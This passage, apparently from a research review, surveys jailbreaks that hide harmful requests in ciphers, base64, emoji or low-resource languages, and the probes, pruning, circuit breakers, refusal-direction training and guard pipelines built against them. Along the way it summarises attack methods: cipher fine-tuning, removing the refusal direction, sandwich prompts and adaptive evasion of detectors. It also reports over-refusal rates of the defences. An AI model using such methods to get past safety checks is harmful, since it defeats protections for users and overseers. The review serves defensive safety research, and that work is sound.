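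Verma and colleagues also built a version for images, using the hidden states of Molmo-7B. It caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests shown as text in an image when the text was rotated, mirrored or disguised by replacing words, but only 0.4% when the text was in base64. If Molmo-7B cannot decode base64 from an image, these misses do little harm, since the model could not answer the request either. They would matter if a developer used the probe to protect a more capable model.

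### A refusal signal that comes too late

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked inside three small models to find where a cipher interrupts refusal. The study focuses on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. In each model, Frank found a head near the middle of the network, called the gate, that helps start a refusal. Later heads strengthen the signal. The gate is in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and layer 13 of both Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

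The cipher replaced each letter with another chosen at random, and the model learned the rule from examples in the prompt. Phi and Gemma received 120 harmful requests, and Qwen received 120 questions on sensitive topics in Chinese politics, a few of which it refuses. Frank scored the hidden states along a direction pointing from harmless or uncontroversial prompts to sensitive ones, at the layer where the score was highest.

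| Model | Score in plain text | Score in cipher | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70 |

In Qwen, the enciphered sensitive questions scored well below 110.5, the average for uncontroversial questions in plain text. Frank also measured the gate's influence by swapping its output between matched prompts and recording how far the score moved. On sensitive prompts, the cipher reduced this effect by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and 70% in Qwen. The models rarely refused and mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle.

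Phi's results resemble the example in which decoding finishes too late. At the gate, enciphered harmful requests scored about the same as harmless ones, but between layers 24 and 29 their scores rose above the harmless level. Frank warns that this rise doesn't prove the model had understood the request, because processing a cipher could also raise the score.

Harmless enciphered prompts would help to separate these explanations, but Frank's comparison prompts were in plain text. A low score for harmful enciphered prompts is also hard to interpret without harmless enciphered prompts for comparison, because the harmful ones might still score higher, as they do in Swahili.

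Frank then tried to restore refusal by recording the gate's output on the plain-text version of each prompt and inserting it while the model processed the enciphered version. In Phi, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, according to an automatic count that nobody checked by hand. Qwen refused none of the prompts, even when Frank inserted the outputs of ten heads.

Frank cautions against reading much into the Qwen result. By the same automatic count, Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 questions in plain text, so there was little refusal to restore. The experiment also changed only attention heads, and only at the last token of the prompt, so it cannot show whether later layers reconstruct the request or whether a broader change would have worked. Even the success in Phi would be hard to use as a defence, because the system would need the decoded prompt, and if it had that, it could pass it to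 a filter instead.

Steering also failed in a small experiment. Adding the direction to enciphered prompts at strengths of 10 and 20 did not change the kind of answer the model gave. These strengths may have been too low, since Frank used up to 50 on plain text. Steering may instead need to build on a signal already present in the model's hidden states, in which case the added direction might not cause a refusal while the model is working out the cipher.

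Frank limits the claim to this one cipher. Base64 weakened the signal similarly, but that test used only eight prompts and one model. Frank suggests placing detectors at several depths so that later ones can catch what earlier ones miss, but has not tested this as a defence.

### Probes on models trained to use a cipher

A probe should work better if the model has learned the cipher well. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests this in a different kind of attack. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them its weights. An attacker can use this service to teach the model a cipher with harmless text, then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. The attacker can then send new enciphered questions and decode the replies. To a filter, the enciphered training data looks like gibberish,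 or like harmless poetry if the cipher hides a word in each line of a poem.

This differs from an ordinary jailbreak prompt in three ways that matter for a probe:

- The attacker has changed the model's weights, and some of its safety training may be gone.
- The model has practised the cipher on many examples, so it is more likely to decode a question while reading it.
- The company can prepare by fine-tuning its own copies of the model on known ciphers and training a probe on all of them.

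The study trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at layer 32 of Llama-3.1-70B, using data from several harmless fine-tuned models and four models trained on ciphers. The probe monitored users' prompts to the fine-tuned models, not the fine-tuning data. The table compares how many harmful prompts the probe and other monitors caught in three ciphers missing from the probe's training data.

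| Monitor | Letter substitution with a new key (%) | Words hidden in poetry (%) | New family of cipher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Separate Claude model | 100.0 | 80.7 | 100.0 |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The probe's main advantage is that the fine-tuned model has learned the cipher's rule and its hidden states reflect that. On the poetry cipher, the separate Claude model missed about a fifth of the hidden messages, even though it had instructions to watch for them, because a poem looks innocent to a reader who does not know the rule.

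A probe trained only on plain text detected harm poorly in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved detection, and each further family helped a little more. The study concludes that the model represents harm in a way that does not depend on the cipher.

A simpler explanation for the sudden improvement is that the probe learned to flag all enciphered text. Every enciphered prompt in the benchmark is harmful, because the study does not define harmless use of an attacker's model, so a probe that did this would get a perfect score. It would also need only one or two families of cipher to learn to recognise enciphered text from the model's hidden states, which would explain why the improvement was sudden.

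Another result fits this explanation. After training a probe, the team removed the direction it used and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this hundreds of times, and the probes remained almost perfect for about the first 100 directions. The team takes this to mean that harm is represented in many directions, so a defence that relies on one could miss some of it. But reading a cipher probably changes a hidden state in many ways, any of which would be enough to separate these prompts.

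A company offering fine-tuning might be willing to block every enciphered message, since few customers have a legitimate reason to teach a model a secret code. A general chatbot cannot do that as easily, because programmers often paste in base64 and people ask for help with cipher puzzles.

The two settings are also becoming more alike. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn to communicate in a cipher without fine-tuning, and that their safety training weakens or fails when they do.

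### Emoji

Emoji differ from ciphers because no fixed rule turns them back into words. LASA, which trains a model to follow a safety classifier placed at a middle layer, should work on emoji as long as the model represents their meaning by that layer. Yang and colleagues tested it on two kinds of emoji prompt. In high-similarity prompts, the emoji correspond almost one to one with the words of a harmful request. In low-similarity prompts, they tell an abstract story, and the model has to infer the request from it. The table shows attack success rates for LASA and for training methods that use only text.

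| Training method | High similarity (%) | Low similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 33 |
| MPO | 10 | 21 |
| KTO | 7 | 15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 10 |
| LASA | 3 | 11 |
| ORPO | 3 | 4 |

LASA cut attack success on low-similarity prompts from 33% to 11%, but ORPO, which needs no classifier, cut it to 4%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LASA may fail when a model must reason through several steps to find the harmful meaning. Its classifier reads the prompt at a single layer, so it does not flag the prompt to the model if the harmful meaning has not emerged by that layer.

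A model trained to refuse without a classifier could in principle act on a meaning that it works out later. That may explain ORPO's result, but KTO and MPO also work without a classifier and did worse than LASA. ORPO may instead have made the model more suspicious of strange prompts in general. The comparison did not include harmless emoji prompts, which would have shown whether this happened.

The labels are uncertain too. In the paper's example of a low-similarity failure, the model treats the emoji as a scenario about assessing risk and explains them one by one. The paper labels this answer unsafe in the heading but describes it as safe and off-topic in the text. If the judge counted such answers as successful attacks, the attack success rates for low-similarity prompts are too high.

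### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

All the defences described so far need some sign that a request is harmful. Orgad and colleagues avoid this need by pruning the model. They look for weights that help it write harmful answers but matter little for anything else, and set those weights to zero. How the attacker disguised the request, and when the model decoded it, should then matter less.

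Let L be the negative log of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, so a higher L means a less likely answer. For each weight W, the team computes:

score = W × (rate of change of L with respect to W)

Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly minus this score. If W is 2 and the rate of change is −0.3, the score is −0.6. Removing the weight would then raise L by about 0.6, which makes the harmful answer about 45% less likely. Real weights have far smaller effects, and the method has to find many that work together. It has four steps:

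1. Remove the model's refusals and collect its answers to 412 harmful requests in English.
2. Average each weight's score over these answers. The most negative scores mark the weights that contribute most to harmful answers.
3. Score the weights again on 412 everyday instructions and answers from Alpaca. Here the team ignores the sign, because a weight that affects ordinary answers in either direction is worth keeping.
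4. Set to zero the weights that rank highest for harmful answers, except for any that also rank high for ordinary ones.

The procedure removes between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion.

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on 150 harmful requests in base64. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and how useful it was. In Qwen2.5-14B, the share of answers scoring above 0.3 fell from 20.9% to 2.0%, and in Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 17.8% to 3.1%. These drops were much larger than the random variation between runs. However, the attack was fairly weak even before pruning, since most of the original answers were not harmful.

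The method also worked on translated requests, although it used only English examples to find the weights to prune. On requests in nine languages, each combined with a role-play jailbreak in English, pruning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness score from 0.24 to 0.001. Translation alone was a weaker attack, and pruning helped less in the worst case, where Qwen2.5-32B's score on Swahili requests fell from 0.131 to 0.049.

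Pruning works partly by making models refuse more. Pruned models were more cautious in general and turned down more harmless questions about finance, and their scores fell most on instruction-following tests. But extra refusals cannot explain the whole effect, because when the team also disabled refusal almost entirely, harmful requests often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous.

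Pruning may have reduced harmful answers to base64 prompts only because it damaged the models' ability to decode them. Llama gave no harmful answers because it could not decode the prompts. The tests of general ability covered mathematics, programming and knowledge, but not decoding. Asking the pruned models harmless questions in base64 would show whether they can still decode it.

It is also unclear whether the same weights matter when a model writes its answer in a cipher or other encoding. The team identified these weights from answers in plain English, but the most effective base64 attack in Wei and colleagues' early tests encoded both the request and the reply.

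The approach depends on earlier safety training. In models without it, the weights behind harmful answers were much harder to separate from those behind ordinary ones. Further training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues present their work as a way to understand models rather than a defence ready for use.

### Models that decode better

Most of these experiments used models that are poor at ciphers, but models are quickly getting better at them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's ability to answer difficult science questions. It tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length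 before answering.

Much of the difference comes from whether the model can decode the question. In a sample of transcripts, models that decoded the question were much more likely to answer it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Models can now read many encodings that used to be harmless because models could not decode them. Safety tests on older or smaller models therefore provide little evidence about the risk from these encodings.

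Better decoding could help or hurt defenders, depending on when it happens. If stronger models decode more while reading, the signal of harm may form early enough for an ordinary probe to find it. If they decode mainly while reasoning, a probe that reads only the prompt will miss it, even if the model eventually understands the request. Zhu and colleagues tested the models' abilities but not their hidden states, so their results do not settle which is more common. Opus 4.6 kept more of its accuracy when it reasoned at length, which suggests that at least some of the decoding happens during reasoning.

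For such models, the obvious defence is to keep the probe running while the model writes. Once the model has written the decoded request in its reasoning, the hidden states for those words should look much like those for any English request, so a probe trained on English should have a good chance of flagging it. Anthropic's probe for weapons requests already works this way. A model that reasons and answers entirely in encoded text would be harder to catch, because the decoded words might never appear.

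Zhu and colleagues also used 25 harmful prompts to test the classifier that Anthropic uses to block dangerous biology requests. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past it. One complex cipher got past it on 52% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. The test did not measure the effect of hidden states separately from the rest of the system.

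## Do defences built into the hidden states survive attack?

Defences built into the hidden states do not reliably survive attack. Most results come from fixed lists of harmful requests, and a defence that does well on such a list often fails when an attacker designs prompts to get around it. Anyone with a copy of the model can also remove the defence. The most promising response is to disturb a model's hidden states during training and teach it to refuse harmful requests anyway. DeepRefusal, one such method, cut attack success to below 6% in five languages without extra training data in those languages.

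### What the attacker can see and change

A benchmark such as MultiJail uses the same prompts for every model, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the prompt until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Attack success rates near zero had been reported for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a selection of the cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in an online contest collectively succeeded every time.

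Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Most users of ChatGPT or Claude see only the model's replies, though some services also reveal the probabilities of the next token. Someone who downloads an open model such as Llama has the weights and can read or change every hidden state.

Steering, gates and probes are extra code that runs alongside the model, so people who run their own copy can leave that code out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes external safeguards as trivial to disable for this reason. A defence trained into the weights, such as MLC, is harder to remove. But the same paper warns that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this expensive. A company can fix or withdraw a closed model if it discovers a flaw, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

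Closed models are also partly exposed to this problem. Some companies let customers fine-tune them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop models from writing harmful answers, however the attacker phrased the request. Their training moves the hidden states of harmful answers away from their original positions and keeps those of harmless text in place. Some training examples omit the request and include only the harmful answer, so that the model's existing refusals don't interfere with the training.

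Let h₀ be a hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model, and h the state for the same text in the model being trained. The two loss terms are:

L(harmful) = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

L(harmless) = ‖h₀ − h‖

The first term is 1 when the new state points the same way as the old one and 0 when the two are perpendicular. In the two-number example, if a harmful state at (6,2) shrinks to (3,1), the first term is still 1 because the direction has not changed. If the state moves to (−2,6), the term is 0. The second term is the distance that a harmless state has moved, so it is 1 for a shift from (2,2) to (2,3).

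At step t of T, training minimises:

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L(harmful) + α(t/2T) × L(harmless)

Training started with all the weight on the harmful term and ended with equal weight on the two terms. It took about 20 minutes on one processor. Under attack, the resulting models often began a harmful answer and then produced meaningless text.

The average attack success rate across ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. One of the tests used harmful requests translated into six languages.

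| Language | Mistral: before (%) | Mistral: after (%) | Llama-3: before (%) | Llama-3: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 50.7 | 6.6 | 26.6 | 3.7 |
| Ukrainian | 50.7 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 31.2 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 6.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Guaraní | 14.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Average | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |

Most of the improvement came in languages that the models handle fairly well. There was little room for improvement in Zulu, probably because these small models could rarely write a useful answer in it. A version of Mistral trained against known attacks did better on this test, averaging 4.7%, but much worse over all ten tests (31.7%).

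Circuit breakers also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. Those requests were all in English.

### The re-evaluation

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found that the original tests had overstated the defence's robustness. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3 for an attack that needs access to the weights. A stronger version of the same attack succeeded on 100% of requests in both models, partly because the attacker was given up to 20 answers per request. Without the extra answers, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%.

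The attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so circuit breakers offered no visible protection against it. Schwinn and Geisler note that the attack mainly threatens open models, because it requires access that users of closed models don't have.

Later results are more worrying for closed models. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers on every request in an English benchmark by changing only the text of the prompt. Their attacker could make many attempts and received a score after each one. A company might stop such an attacker by monitoring for repeated attempts, but that protection would not come from the circuit breakers.

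None of these re-evaluations repeated the multilingual test. The figures for translated requests may be accurate for someone who machine-translates a request and sends it once, but they are weak evidence of how the defences would hold up against a persistent attacker, who can combine translation with other methods or go back to English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages and found that the models were safer in high-resource languages when given ordinary harmful requests, but more vulnerable to adversarial ones.

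### Detectors that the attacker knows about

Zou and colleagues also used their training data to build a probe that checks every token of a reply and stops the model if it detects harm. On five English tests, the probe reduced Llama-3's average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, at a similar rate of false alarms. But the attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the probe.

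JBShield is a detector that computes two scores from a prompt's hidden states, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its developers reported 0% attack success on Llama-3-8B for one family of attacks. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack of that kind to evade the detector, and it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average.

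Their replacement measures how closely a prompt's hidden states match the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives a list of 15 numbers, x. If μ is the average list for ordinary prompts and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together, the detector computes:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

A large D means the combination is unusual, even if each number looks normal by itself. For example, if harmless prompts score low at two layers and harmful ones score high at both, a prompt that scores low at one and high at the other resembles neither group. The best attack Derya and Sunar could design against the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

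Seven per cent is a large improvement, but the defence's own designers ran the test, which makes it weaker evidence than a test by outsiders. Like the few-shot gate, the detector would probably need calibrating in each language, or it might treat ordinary Swahili as unusual.

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes for Gemini against attackers who adapt. Because Gemini's users do not have its weights, Google can retrain a probe when someone finds a way past it.

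### Latent adversarial training

Targeted latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbed hidden states instead of trying to detect them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the prompt's hidden states that makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. A limit on the size of δ keeps it from destroying the prompt's meaning.
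2. With δ in place, update the model's weights so that it refuses.

If L(answer | h) is low when the model is likely to give that answer, the steps are:

choose δ to minimise L(harmful answer | h + δ)

choose the weights to minimise L(refusal | h + δ)

Training does not require the prompt that would cause such a change. In principle, one disturbance during training can stand in for many jailbreaks, including translations that weaken the refusal signal. The team also trained the model on harmless conversations to keep it useful.

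The most effective attack in English on the original Llama-3-8B succeeded 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and adding adversarial training on both the input and the hidden states reduced it to 6.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, but its general knowledge score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The team still found some successful attack prompts by hand.

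MULBERE (Dunca et al., 2025) extends the method to several languages. Training in more than one makes sense because a disturbance computed from English prompts may not resemble what happens to the hidden states of a Yoruba prompt, where the signal of harm can be weak from the start.

### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, chose a more specific disturbance. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random places while the model trains, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on it. If v is the direction, each hidden state becomes:

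h − q × m × vvᵀh

Here q is randomly 1 or 0 for each layer, and m is randomly 1 or 0 for each token in that layer. Removal happens only when both are 1. Each is 1 with probability 0.5, so removal affects about a quarter of the hidden states. The team computes v once, before training. Some training examples also open with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which teaches the model to stop partway through.

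The table compares attack success on Llama-3-8B in English. In the last two columns, the attacker removes the refusal direction, computed either from the original model or from the defended one.

| Defence | Requests disguised as code (%) | Direction from original model (%) | Direction from defended model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Refusal training | 58.8 | 70.8 | 83.5 |
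| Circuit breakers | 45.7 | 48.0 | 1.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 49.2 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Latent adversarial training barely helped when the attacker removed the direction, perhaps because it prepared the model only for small changes to the prompt's hidden states. DeepRefusal trains the model against this same attack, so its result on requests disguised as code, which were not part of its training, is better evidence of general robustness. But the code attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and removing the recomputed direction succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2.

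Xie and colleagues then tested 440 harmful prompts in each of five languages, taken from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Each cell gives attack success before and after DeepRefusal training.

| Model | Chinese (%) | French (%) | Tamil (%) | Marathi (%) | Malayalam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.09 / 0.45 | 22.27 / 0.23 | 20.23 / 0.45 | 29.32 / 0.45 | 28.18 / 0.68 |
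| Llama-2-7B | 20.68 / 5.23 | 17.95 / 4.55 | 4.09 / 0.23 | 11.82 / 0.45 | 4.32 / 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.18 / 4.09 | 57.27 / 4.55 | 8.86 / 3.18 | 21.36 / 5.91 | 24.55 / 5.91 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.09 / 2.05 | 18.86 / 0.68 | 16.59 / 1.14 | 24.55 / 3.86 | 12.05 / 0.91 |

Attack success fell in all 20 cases, without any changes to the method for particular languages. This would be expected if the languages share a refusal mechanism. If refusal in several languages depends on the same direction, then training the model to refuse without it in English should help in the others too.

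General caution could explain part of the improvement. On 200 harmless English prompts that sound dangerous, Llama-3 refused 20.0% after training that never removed the direction, 28.5% after training that removed it with the chosen probability, and 49.5% after training that always removed it. Xie and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in the five other languages, and they give no over-refusal rates for the original models. The multilingual test also used fixed translations, so it does not show whether DeepRefusal would withstand an adaptive attacker writing in Tamil.

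Its comparison with circuit breakers probably contains an error. The paper reports that circuit breakers cut Llama-3's school mathematics score from 75.44% to 42.84%, but it lists the same mathematics and general knowledge scores for both Llama-3 and Mistral with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers barely changed Llama-3's mathematics score, from 78.6% to 78.5%.

### One direction, many languages

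Attackers can suppress refusal in many languages by removing the same direction that defenders can add to restore it. Ivanova found that removing the English direction from Qwen2.5-14B raised compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 99% in Belarusian. It also brought compliance close to 100% in Bashkir and Tajik, where adding the direction had worked only partly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that removing the English direction from Gemma-2-9B raised compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba from an already high 57% to 87%.

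Attackers who hold the weights gain more from the shared direction than defenders do, because they need only English prompts to find it and removing it works more completely than adding it. Users of a closed model cannot edit its hidden states, so the direction mostly helps defenders there, although some prompts can suppress it indirectly.

*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples in one language made the model less safe in all the languages tested, without reducing its multilingual knowledge. DeepRefusal's tests don't include attacks of this kind.

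Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety by accident. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes experiments with such data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, and the change did not show up in general ability scores. A company that fine-tunes a defended model on Swahili customer service chats should therefore repeat its safety tests in every language it supports.

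Some newer defences try to make the refusal direction harder to find or remove. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to obscure it. After an attacker removed the direction, refusal scores were higher with the defence than without it, by 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B. But Gemma gave about as many harmful answers as before and lost more of its general ability than Llama did.

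*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests an approach that takes fewer resources. In a model with 1 billion parameters, refusals that always began the same way concentrated the refusal signal in a few directions. Varied openings could spread the signal out and make it harder to remove. Refusals written in many languages would naturally begin differently, so multilingual safety training might reduce this weakness as well as closing gaps in coverage.

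These defences are hard to rank because their developers tested them against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests for open models, including multilingual attacks, fine-tuning and changes to hidden states. Testing DeepRefusal and MULBERE on it, along with harmless requests in every language, would show how much of their protection survives once an attacker has the weights.

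## Is it better to translate the input and filter it?

A developer can turn each request into plain English and run a guard model on the result, instead of working on the hidden states. This works with any chat model, even one whose weights the developer cannot see, and it produces English text that a moderator can check. But its accuracy is limited by the quality of the translation. In a test covering 132 languages, one such pipeline was 97.2% accurate on English text and 70.4% accurate overall. Guards that read the original language don't lose accuracy to translation, though at least one wrongly flags most harmless requests in some groups of languages.

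### How the pipeline works

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Detect the language or encoding of the request. Plain English goes straight to step 3.
2. Translate the request into English, or decode it.
3. Give the English version to a guard model, which labels it safe or unsafe.
4. Block the request if the label is unsafe. Otherwise, send the original request to the chat model.

The chat model receives the original request, so a bad translation does not make its answer worse. But a bad translation can cause the guard to miss a harmful request that the chat model still interprets correctly.

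Suppose that translation preserves the harm in 85% of harmful Swahili requests, and that the guard catches 95% of those and misses all the rest. Then:

recall = 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The pipeline catches about 81% of harmful requests. A perfect guard would raise this to 85%. A translator that preserved the harm in 95% of requests would raise it to 90%. In a language where translation preserves the harm only half the time, the pipeline catches about 48%.

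A developer could also run a second guard on the original text and block the request if either guard flags it. If the second guard catches 60% of the harmful requests that the first one misses, recall rises from 81% to 92%. But if each guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the two together wrongly flag nearly 10%.

### X-Guard

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built this pipeline for 132 languages. Their translator was mBART-50, a small open model from 2020 that covers about 50 languages. They suspected it had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained it further on a million examples of chatbot answers and their translations. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages the model already covered. In the new languages it rose from 3.6 to 19.1, which is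 still poor. The guard is a separate 3-billion-parameter model that writes a short assessment before it gives a label.

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested the pipeline on translations of 500 chatbot answers, using labels from a panel of AI models. Accuracy was 97.2% in English, where the pipeline skips translation, and 70.4% across all the languages. They traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. If the guard guessed at random whenever the translation lost the meaning, and otherwise did as well as in English, the translator must have preserved the meaning of only about 43% of the texts.

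The paper also compares X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard that reads the original text, in seven languages other than English. X-Guard was more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and less accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. Its average accuracy was 78%, compared with 79% for Llama Guard. (One column of the table has no heading, so these results assume that the guards appear in order of size, as they do in the paper's English table.) In English, X-Guard scored 97.2% and Llama Guard 92.4%. X-Guard's classifier therefore seems to be better, at least by the standards of the AI panel that also labelled its training data, but translation seems to cancel out that advantage in the other languages.

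X-Guard did better against the sandwich attack, which hides a harmful question between two harmless ones and mixes several languages. Its pipeline detects the mixture and translates the questions one at a time. It classified 83 of 100 test prompts correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard.

The 70.4% figure is weak evidence of how well the approach could work today, because current language models translate much better than mBART-50. However, these models may refuse to translate harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard trained in 46 languages, describes using several large models to translate the training data. The models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a language, and more in low-resource languages. A filter could treat such a refusal as a sign of harm.

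A fluent translation that softens the request is more dangerous, because nothing in the translation reveals the error. HaloGuard's developers used another AI model to check for such errors, but in a trial on Amharic that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found to be accurate. Translations may be hardest to check in the languages where checking is most needed.

Some older evidence favours translating first. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bell and colleagues that translating text before classifying it detected toxic language better than multilingual classifiers did, especially in low-resource languages. It is unclear whether this holds for harmful requests, which are often politely worded.

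### Decoding before filtering

The same pipeline can decode text instead of translating it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* on models that accept both text and images. They disguised harmful requests in eleven ways. Five rewrote the text, for example as base64, formal logic or program code, and six put it in an image, which a text-only guard cannot process.

The recover-and-reguard defence uses the chat model itself as the decoder. The model first copies out any text in the image, then restates the request in plain words without answering it. A guard checks the plain version. In the full defence, the guard also checks the text from before decoding, and the system blocks the request if the guard flags either version.

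Since an attacker can try several disguises, the team counted a request as a successful attack if any of the eleven produced a harmful answer. This gave success rates about four times as high as the average for a single disguise. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 harmful requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate on harmless requests from the OR-Bench-Hard benchmark. Without a guard, the figures were 89% and 25.8%.

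| Guard | Guard alone (%) | With decoding (%) | Checking both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 / 48.2 | 68 / 62.3 | 43 / 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49.3 | 68 / 62.0 | 50 / 83.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65.2 | 71 / 59.2 | 63 / 84.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 / 29.0 | 78 / 33.2 | 49 / 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44.3 | 81 / 47.2 | 58 / 61.8 |

Decoding alone helped three of the guards but made Llama Guard 3 worse, mainly because of requests disguised as program code. Llama Guard blocked 94% of these when it was given the code itself, but only 21% after the chat model had restated them in plain words. The restatement evidently left out whatever Llama Guard had detected in the code.

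Checking both versions lowered attack success for every guard, but over-refusal rose above 80% for three of the five. In tests on this chat model and a second one, no configuration cut attack success to 40% or less while keeping over-refusal below 70%. Adding a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote lowered attack success to 30% but left over-refusal at 84%.

Encoded text may be an easier case than these averages suggest. With WildGuard, decoding raised over-refusal on images from 17% to 57% but lowered it on text from 79% to 68%. WildGuard could not read the text inside images until it was decoded, and then it flagged much of the harmless text too. It already received the encoded text, which may have looked more suspicious than the plain version. Even with decoding, 18% to 27% of the requests, depending on the guard, got through only when disguised as code.

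### Guards that read the original language

A multilingual guard classifies the request without translating it. It still depends on translation, because developers usually make much of its training data by translating English examples. PolyGuard, the usual baseline, was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, aimed to cover 100 languages with a guard of only 0.5 billion parameters. They translated a set of prompts into every language, averaged the hidden states that an older multilingual model produced for each language, and used these averages to sort the languages into eight clusters. They then trained the guard on 13 languages, one or two from each cluster, hoping that training in Hindi, for example, would carry over to related languages. This seemed to work, since the larger version's average F1 score over six tests was 86.3% in English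 and between 82.6% and 86.3% in 11 low-resource languages missing from the training data.

Those averages make CREST look better than it is, because several of its tests contain only harmful prompts, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half its prompts are harmless, so flagging everything would score 66.7%. CREST scored 78.1% on it in English, 71.5% in Hausa and 68.6% in Thai, where it was barely better than flagging everything.

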